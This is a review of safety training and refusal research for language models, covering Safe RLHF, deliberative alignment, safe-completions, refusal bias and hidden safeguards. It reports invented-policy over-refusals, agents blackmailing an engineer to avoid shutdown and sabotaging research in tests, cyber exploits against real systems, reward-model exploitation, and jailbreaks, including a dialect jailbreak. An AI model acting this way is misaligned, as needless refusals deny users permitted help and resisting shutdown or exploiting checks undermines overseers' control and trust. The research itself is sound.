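In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies, and that choice mixes helpfulness with safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the two qualities separately. The annotators marked each reply as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when a single choice covered both.

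From these labels, the researchers trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. A reply with a positive cost counts as harmful, and one with a negative cost as harmless. Training then maximised

E[R(x, y)] − λ · (E[C(x, y)] + d).

The constant d sets how strict the limit on average cost is, and the multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. The software raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average is below. So λ changes during training, but at any moment it is the same for every prompt.

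Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open model, through three rounds of this training. Harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. Seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance than the self-adjusting λ. But these comparisons don't show how often the model refused harmless requests, because a model can win on helpfulness overall and still refuse some of them.

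### When safe replies make up for unsafe ones

Suppose a model answers two prompts and the replies have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second reply is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of at most zero for every reply, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every possible reply.

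Averaging can also make a model too careful with harmless prompts. Suppose a plain answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2, while an answer full of warnings has a reward of 1 and a cost of −10. Both are safe. At λ = 0.5, the plain answer scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the one full of warnings scores 1 + 5 = 6, so training favours it.

Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost with max(C, 0), so that only positive costs count. The two replies in the first example now have costs of 0 and 5, so the safe one can't cancel the unsafe one. In the second example, both answers have a cost of 0 and the plain one scores higher, 2 to 1. In practice, the software sorts each batch of replies into safe and unsafe, trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and applies the penalty only to the unsafe ones. The multiplier λ can rise up to a cap but never falls.

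The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The first two columns of results come from the cost model's judgments and the last from GPT-4's, mostly on different prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Replies with a cost of zero or less | Replies GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
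| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation. On Llama, the average cost was far below zero, but nearly a quarter of the replies had a cost above zero. RePO also slightly raised the average helpfulness reward for both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

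GPT-4's figures are probably the better measure of safety. RePO was trained against the same cost model that produced the first two columns, so some of the gain there could come from replies that exploit the cost model's mistakes. But GPT-4's figures also favor RePO by a wide margin. As with Safe RLHF, the helpfulness measures don't count false refusals separately.

A different weakness of Safe RLHF is that a model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a separate test. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. They then measure costs on prompts held back from training and calculate an upper bound:

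average cost + t · (standard deviation / √m).

Here m is the number of held-back replies, and t depends on how much confidence the developer wants. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Suppose the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5. At 95% confidence, the bound is about −0.09 with 400 replies, so the model passes. With 100 replies, the bound is about +0.33, so the model fails even though its average cost is the same.

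Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that it produced safe models with high probability. But "safe" still means safe on average. If half of a model's 400 replies had a cost of −10 and the other half had a cost of 5, its bound would be about −1.9 and it would pass easily. The guarantee also depends on the cost model scoring harm correctly.

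### Reasoning about written rules

All of these methods teach a model through scores, so it has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI instead taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They place the relevant policy in the system prompt, give the model a safety-related request, and collect its reasoning and answer. A second model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
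3. They remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from a model that can read the policy.

Meta had similarly trained Llama 2 to behave as if a safety prompt were present. The main difference is that OpenAI's training examples include the reasoning, so the model learns to recall the rules and apply them to the request. In one case, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, infers that the user is trying to get around the policy, and refuses.

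In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reports both kinds of error for o1 and the older GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: no unsafe output | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic WildChat conversations: no unsafe output | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images: no unsafe output | 99% | 96% |
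| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 produced unsafe output less often than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. With images, o1 produced slightly more unsafe output but answered twice as many harmless requests. GPT-4o had avoided unsafe output partly by refusing about half of the harmless requests. If any safe output counts as a correct refusal, discriminability (d') on the image tests rose from about 2.3 for GPT-4o to 3.5 for o1.

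These results don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. Progress was also uneven, since an earlier version, o1-preview, answered 97.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts and did slightly better than o1 on the difficult harmful requests.

Reasoning can also cause false refusals, because a model may apply a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 102,000 o1-preview replies to synthetic prompts and found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model refused to help with a study plan for a Chinese university because it reasoned that writing the plan would be a form of academic cheating. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), an exploratory study, found that o1 did not use safety reasoning on every request. It also includes a benign request that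 o1 refused even though the user had explained that it was for safety research.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi praised the results on ordinary misuse but noted that most of the jailbreaks in the tests targeted models that don't reason this way. Attackers will probably develop new ones aimed at the reasoning. Thezvi also argued that the method only helps a model follow written rules, so it can't correct bad rules or make a model care about their purpose. A reader commented on the post that a rule against causing some harm doesn't tell the model what to do when an answer has only a small chance of causing it. The decision rule based on L_b and L_h would settle this, but only if the policy specified the losses.

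Smaller developers can use a cheaper version of the approach. *STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, presents 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about safety policies. Training on them improved the safety scores of open reasoning models by 40% on average and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1%. Some unsafe behaviour may survive such training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in these models to the base model they started from, and uses that attribution to improve safety while the model is running.

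### Grading the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment originally taught o1 and o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse, and that decision could depend on small changes in wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when a user asked for the specifications of a circuit for igniting a fireworks material at a distance, but refused when the same question began with "Tell me how to light" the material. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses a similar question to illustrate dual use, since the user could be planning a holiday display, a school project or a bomb.

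Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. It trains a model to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply then receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations of the policy get s = 0 and minor ones something in between. A refusal can still earn a fairly high h if its suggestions are useful.

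Suppose a full answer to the fireworks question has h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A high-level answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours it even when it is unclear whether the user is planning a display or an attack.

Multiplying the scores also lets extra help outweigh a minor violation. A reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 scores 0.7 overall, more than the high-level answer. How often this happens depends on how low the safety model scores borderline content.

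OpenAI also had to change its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, the model was supposed to refuse requests that resembled a search for advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. For example, the model can describe common tactics of car thieves in general terms but not give instructions. It must still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

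Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. The next table shows human reviewers' judgements on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair |
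|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

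The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safe-completions did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably minor. A reward that tolerates small violations would produce roughly this pattern.

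It is less clear how much safe-completions reduce false refusals. Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal at 1, and averaged the scores of safe replies only. In the controlled pair, the score rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. Much of the gain therefore came from better replies to harmful requests. Some of the people making those requests may have had good reasons, because the grader tended to label dual-use prompts as malicious.

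A high-level answer can also be a false refusal. When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give the numbers and recommended industry standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. A licensed technician would still have to look for the answer elsewhere. Under the grading instructions in *Refuse without Refusal*, this reply would count as a refusal because it withholds the core information. Like falling back to a weaker model, giving a high-level answer reduces the harm of refusing but doesn't identify who should have received the full answer.

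*ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues this more limited goal with activation steering. It aims to make refusals more useful by adding an explanation and safe alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. If it works as intended, d' and the criterion c stay the same, but users lose less from each false refusal.

### How the wording of training refusals affects false refusals

A model trained to refuse only harmful requests can still learn to refuse harmless ones, depending on how the example refusals are written. In most safety datasets, a refusal begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains why. *Refuse without Refusal* tests the effect of each part by fine-tuning four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the structure and wording of the replies to the harmful ones.

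The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each cell gives the share of harmful AdvBench requests the model answered, then the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 2%, 39% | 1%, 49% |
| Stock refusal only | 3%, 48% | 5%, 56% |
| Reason, then the stock refusal | 2%, 60% | 3%, 60% |
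| Reason only | 2%, 71% | 4%, 75% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4%, 80% | 6%, 83% |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that Llama answered, with no measurable change on AdvBench. Its compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. Jailbreaks succeeded almost equally often with and without the phrase (21% and 20% for Llama, 16% and 15% for Mistral).

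According to the researchers, a model trained to give the same refusal to many different harmful requests learns to connect it with superficial features, such as the words "blow up". After training with the stock phrase, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it gave instructions for the balloon and warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous. A reason that names the requested action probably helps because it identifies what makes that request harmful.

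Removing the phrase clearly improved Llama's discrimination on AdvBench and XSTest, raising d' from about 1.8 to 2.6. For Mistral, d' rose only from about 2.3 to 2.4, so most of the change was a shift in the criterion towards answering. The Mistral figures are also imprecise, because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, and small differences in a refusal rate near 100% have a large effect on d'.

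These models refused far more safe prompts than current production models do. The researchers trained them on only 256 safety examples and deliberately started from models without earlier instruction training. The results are good evidence that the form of a refusal matters in a small safety dataset, but they don't show how much a company with a much larger dataset would gain by changing the wording of its refusals.

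### Have newer models improved on both errors?

If training is getting better at teaching models when to be careful, each new generation should refuse fewer harmless requests and give fewer unsafe answers. A May 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas allows this comparison for open-weight models. It covers 21 models and four benchmarks, with more than 7.1 million replies generated by greedy decoding. Two language models classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

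The next table follows two model families through three generations on OR-Bench. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that led to unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2 | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Qwen's first step was mostly a trade-off. Unsafe content fell sharply, but false refusals more than tripled. The second step reversed that increase without bringing back the unsafe content. If any safe reply to a toxic prompt counts as a success, d' rose from about 4.1 to 4.6 and then to 5.4, so both steps also brought some real improvement.

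Llama's false refusals fell by about two thirds between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Unsafe content rose slightly, but the rise is well within the margin of error. The drop in false refusals varies by benchmark, though. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama 2 refused 6.62% of benign prompts, Llama 3 refused 17.08% and Llama 3.1 refused 8.61%.

Learning to reason did not by itself make models more careful. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter R1 model by training a Qwen 2.5 model on examples of reasoning. The R1 model produced unsafe content for 15.69% of toxic OR-Bench prompts, while Qwen's own chat model of the same size produced none. Their false refusal rates were almost the same, at 0.13% and 0.17%. OpenAI's results with o1 are therefore probably due in large part to training the model to reason about safety rules in particular.

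Overall rates also hide differences between groups of people. Llama 3.1 refused 16.32% of benign ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average. Llama 3 refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata, a model developed for India, made the opposite error, producing harmful content for 8.99% of the hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the audit. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets contain many examples of racial and religious hatred and fewer about disability.

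Small changes in harmful compliance are hard to interpret because the two judges often disagreed about it. Across models, their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356, compared with 0.990 for false refusals. One judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama 3.1's replies to toxic ToxiGen prompts, and the other found it in 1.12%. That gap is larger than most of the differences between generations in the table, though smaller than Qwen's initial drop from 4.30%.

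The audit also covers no models newer than around the start of 2025, and none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Evidence on later models is mixed in the same way. In AgentAbstain's tests, GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling when to act, while DeepSeek's newer model was mainly more likely to act than its older one. Jordan's August 2026 tests show that leading models now refuse very few XSTest prompts, but the tests did not measure whether the same models had become more likely to answer harmful prompts.

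## What goes wrong when caution depends on the input?

Training and classifiers can both make a system's caution depend on the request, but the system may then react to features of the request that should not matter. It may answer a harmless question in one wording and refuse it in another, or treat users differently when they mention their race. Users may not know that the system is holding back, and caution learned on one kind of task may be missing on another.

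Uniform settings rarely solve these problems, because most still work through a model that reads the input. Visible notices can show users when a system has held back, and broader training has made caution carry over to more situations. There is much less evidence on how to fix unstable or unequal refusals.

### Rewordings that change the answer

Any system that answers some requests and refuses others has a boundary, and a small change in wording can move a request across it. An ordinary false refusal rate doesn't show how often this happens, because it scores each prompt separately. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) compared refused prompts with similar ones that the same model answered.

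They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five rewordings of each, for example by making the tone more formal or a keyword harsher. Software kept the rewordings that stayed close to the original meaning, differed enough in spelling and fell in the middle range of an automatic risk score. This left about 10,000 prompts. Nine models answered them at temperature 0, which limits the random flips between runs that Larsen measured.

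The researchers then scored each refusal in three steps:

1. Software found the five answered prompts closest in meaning to the refused one.
2. It measured how differently the model processed the two prompts in each pair. Half the score came from perplexity (how surprising the model finds a text), 40% from the tokens' internal representations and 10% from their probabilities.
3. The average over the five pairs gave the refusal's "confusion index". The "confusion rate" is the share of a model's refusals with an index of at least 0.75.

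| Model | Prompts refused | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |

Mistral refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 refused 500, but about 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold and only two of Qwen's did. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with the same false refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistent their refusals are.

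The threshold of 0.75 exaggerates this difference because most of Mistral's scores lie close to it, while nearly all of Qwen's lie below it. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold of 0.65 would give confusion rates of about 99% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen.

The confusion rate also doesn't measure how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it, because a refused prompt's five neighbours can come from anywhere in the collection and may not be rewordings of it. A high score could even mean that the refused prompts differ in meaning from their neighbours. The share of question groups in which a model refused some versions and answered others would be easier to interpret.

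Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's refusals were most contradictory for low-risk rewordings close to prompts it had answered. In their figures, shared wording seems to matter more than risk. Among rewordings that kept the meaning but few of the original's words, the confusion rate was 27.8% for high-risk prompts and 27.3% for low-risk ones. It was 59.4% for low-risk rewordings that kept more of the original's words. These rates come from only about 18, 11 and 32 refusals, respectively.

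Raising caution for everyone would leave the instability in place, because it would only move the boundary close to different prompts. Llama 2, by far the strictest model in the study, also had the highest confusion rate.

One possible remedy, which the study doesn't test, is to score several rewordings of each request and average the scores. Suppose a classifier has a d' of 2.4 and wording accounts for half the variance in scores within each group. Averaging four versions with independent errors would cut the total variance by 37.5% and raise d' to about 3.0. This would take more computing power, a careless rewording could change the request, and averaging wouldn't help with a dangerous-looking word that every version has to include. Training on reasons instead of stock refusals, as in *Refuse without Refusal*, may help more with such words because it weakens the link between a word and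 a refusal.

### Different refusal rates for different users

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether refusals depend on who the user seems to be. They gave two open-weight models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, users introduced themselves as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, users gave no identity and wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the English dialect of Singapore.

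Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse one who said he was Singaporean. Each version of the instruction had about 2,200 prompts. The next table shows the number of "soft" refusals by Gemma, in which it avoided the task without openly declining.

| How the user wrote | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
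|---|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 630 | 29% |
| Said he was White or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 | 19% |
| AAVE, no stated identity | 116 | 5% |
| Standard American English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 0.7% |

Most of the drop in refusals for AAVE and Singlish seems to come from leaving out the self-introduction, although Haq and Saldías describe the low rates as a "dialect jailbreak". When the user gave no identity, Gemma refused slightly fewer prompts in standard English than in AAVE. Only Singlish had a clearly lower rate than standard English.

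It is also unclear how many of these refusals were about safety. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit, and the largest number of those, 15, went to the user who said he was White. Many of the others were requests for the full prompt, a reasonable response to an unfinished sentence. The comparison is still good evidence that changing one word about a user's race can change the service he gets.

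Refusal counts can also miss vague answers. When users said they were Black or Singaporean, the models' replies about a politician convicted of corruption mostly mentioned "legal trouble" or the misuse of campaign funds. When users wrote in AAVE or Singlish, the replies stated the conviction or the prison term.

A user's fluency and education may also affect the answers they get. Haq and Saldías summarise an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were less accurate for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States, and withheld information from them more often.

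*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that giving the model a persona in the prompt significantly affected refusal rates for almost all models and datasets. However, personas with similar meanings also had different rates. Some of the gap in refusal rates between two groups may therefore come from the same sensitivity to wording that affects paraphrases, rather than from prejudice. A fair test needs several descriptions of each group.

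Refusals also depend on whom a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared responses to harmful prompts that targeted different groups. Among religious groups, every model refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. Among nationalities, prompts targeting Mexicans always had one of the three highest refusal rates, while those targeting Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest.

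More refusals may better protect a group from abusive text, but they can also make harmless conversation about the group harder, as Al Hasan and Biswas found for Llama 3.1 and prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A model that refuses both harmful and harmless prompts about a group more often may simply have a lower criterion for refusing prompts about that group. The two studies mostly used different models, so they don't establish that a lower criterion is the cause.

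### Would a uniform setting be fairer?

A uniform setting can still produce more errors for some groups than for others. Earlier research cited by Haq and Saldías found that harmful-content detectors flagged African American English disproportionately, even when the text didn't mention race. Suppose a classifier gives one group's harmless requests scores that are 0.3 standard deviations too high. A cutoff that falsely refuses 4.0% of everyone else's harmless requests will refuse 7.3% of that group's. If the developer tightens the cutoff for everyone until the 4.0% rate rises to 6.7%, the 7.3% rate will rise to 11.5%, and the gap will grow from 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points.

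A uniform setting is fairer only in a narrow sense. A complete block on a subject, for example, treats everyone who asks about it alike, but it burdens the people who need the subject, as it did biologists who used Fable 5. None of these studies shows that a uniform setting equalises false refusals.

A more direct remedy is to remove irrelevant personal details before the safety check. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, Gemma refused far fewer prompts when they contained no self-introduction. Developers could also test pairs of requests that differ only in the user's stated identity and retrain the model or classifier when its decisions differ.

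Dialect is harder to remove. A system could translate each request into standard English first, but Haq and Saldías cite research in which models often distorted the sentiment of African American English. Developers also shouldn't discard all information about users, because verified evidence that someone is a researcher can justify answering a dual-use request.

### Caution that users cannot see

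Users may rely on a deliberately weakened answer, whereas they would know to look elsewhere after a refusal. At launch, one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards operated without notifying users. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models.

According to the system card, which Goldman quotes, this safeguard was "not visible to the user" and used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, instead describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model. In either case, the user got a weaker answer without knowing it.

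Anthropic's terms of service prohibit using Claude to create competing AI systems, and the company argued that the safeguard avoided helping the people most willing to break those terms. It also said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their own chips. Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage".

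Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

The hidden safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, but it probably did damage beyond those requests. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning from Fable 5 now had reason to wonder whether the safeguard had made it worse, even if no classifier had flagged the request.

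The rule for choosing between a fallback and a refusal helps explain why hiding a fallback can be so harmful. A visible fallback is usually less bad for a harmless user than a refusal, because the user gets some help and knows its limits. But a researcher who unknowingly spends a week building on a weakened answer could lose much more than they would have from a refusal. In that case, a refusal would be better for harmless users and give attackers less help. The rule leaves out the main advantage of secrecy, which is that attackers find it harder to get around a safeguard they can't detect.

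### Whose answer did the testers score?

Even announced fallbacks can confuse testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a log entry separate from the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

On Agents' Last Exam, about 35% of tasks triggered the safeguards, and the switch to a fallback model came partway through the task. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, the gap was 1 percentage point. The combined score is a better guide to what a customer gets, while the score without fallbacks is a better measure of Fable 5 itself, at least on the tasks its classifiers allow.

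Testers could separate those results, but the hidden safeguard showed them no notice. A public test of Fable 5's skill at AI development could therefore have understated it without anyone outside Anthropic realising. An understated result would matter for safety as well as for rankings, because outsiders use such tests to judge how much a model could speed up AI research.

Testers can deal with visible fallbacks by publishing scores with and without them, as Vals AI did. They should also give the share of diverted tasks and the test date, because Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time. As another safeguard, Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and Fable 5's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions.

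### Caution that stays close to its training examples

Caution learned in training can also depend on the input in ways that developers didn't intend. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this largely explains why Claude 4 models took harmful actions as agents in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

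As a first remedy, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests. In each scenario, an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means but chose not to. The next table shows how often the resulting models took harmful actions in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
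|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, showing good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader safety training. Narrow training can therefore make a model look safe by removing the misbehaviour that would have alerted its developers to the problem.

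The advice data generalised better, although it looked much less like the tests. In those conversations, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, with no tools. The model trained on them had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader assessment.

The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so practice with ethical dilemmas achieved little by itself.

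Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories didn't focus on blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values when their earlier training documents described different rules.

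These experiments measured harmful actions, so they don't show whether broader training also makes a model refuse harmless requests more often. A model could score well on all three tests by becoming reluctant to act at all. Developers would need to test the model on similar tasks where acting is appropriate, as AgentAbstain does.

Broader training has not solved the problem either. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems. Such gaps may become harder to find by reading a model's reasoning, because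 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some grounds for optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

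The agents could improve their methods because public benchmarks already existed for all ten problems. Claude 4's developers did not have that advantage at first, because they didn't know that the model's caution would fail when it acted as an agent. Automated research can speed up fixing a known gap, but someone still has to find the situations the training missed.

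## When is a global setting unavoidable?

A system can limit its caution to the cases that need it if it can identify them from the request, the user or the situation. When that information is missing, late or unreliable, a developer may have to apply the same level of caution to everyone.

A global setting can be unavoidable in six situations. Two are permanent: people with opposite purposes can send identical requests, and every conditional system needs at least one fixed number and a default for uncertain cases. The other four depend on the tools available: a fact may be impossible to check in time, a limit may have to go into the model before release, a detector may be unreliable, or a check may require too many resources.

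Critics of broad restraint argue that a global setting is often called unavoidable only because nobody has built the right classifier or verification system. This is largely true when the obstacle is that checks are slow and expensive, but less true of open-weight models and disguised requests, where better tools reduce the need for uniform limits but don't eliminate it.

### Identical requests with opposite purposes

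Let x be everything the system can observe about a request, and let f(x) be the probability that it refuses. For any two users A and B:

If x_A = x_B, then f(x_A) = f(x_B).

Among requests that look like x, therefore, H = FA = f(x), and d' = 0.

Suppose 100 people ask the same question about a piece of malware, and one of them plans an attack. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, answering everyone is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, while refusing everyone causes 99. Refusing everyone is better, but no rule based only on the question can stop the attacker without also refusing the other 99 people. Refusing at random doesn't help, because the attacker is as likely as anyone else to get an answer.

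Usually the two groups' requests overlap only partly. H − FA is then at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of requests. This distance is 0 when both groups send the same requests in the same proportions and 1 when they have no requests in common. A model has to treat requests equally only when they look the same, so this argument doesn't by itself justify blocking a whole subject.

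Security work comes close to the extreme case, because attackers and defenders use the same language. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned cyber defence competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained security-sensitive terms. Stating that the work was authorised made refusals more common.

Some of these refusals may be unavoidable for a system that sees only text. An attacker could send the same words and the same claim to be authorised, so a model has reason to give the claim little weight. But refusing more often because of the claim is justified only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to get round their rules, an association that better training could correct.

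The system needs trustworthy information from outside the conversation to tell apart users who send the same words. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and letting users unlock categories of knowledge by verifying themselves. If someone asked about the surface proteins of a virus, the system would place the question in a high-risk category and check whether the user had the required biosafety certification. It would answer if they did and otherwise ask them to complete the verification.

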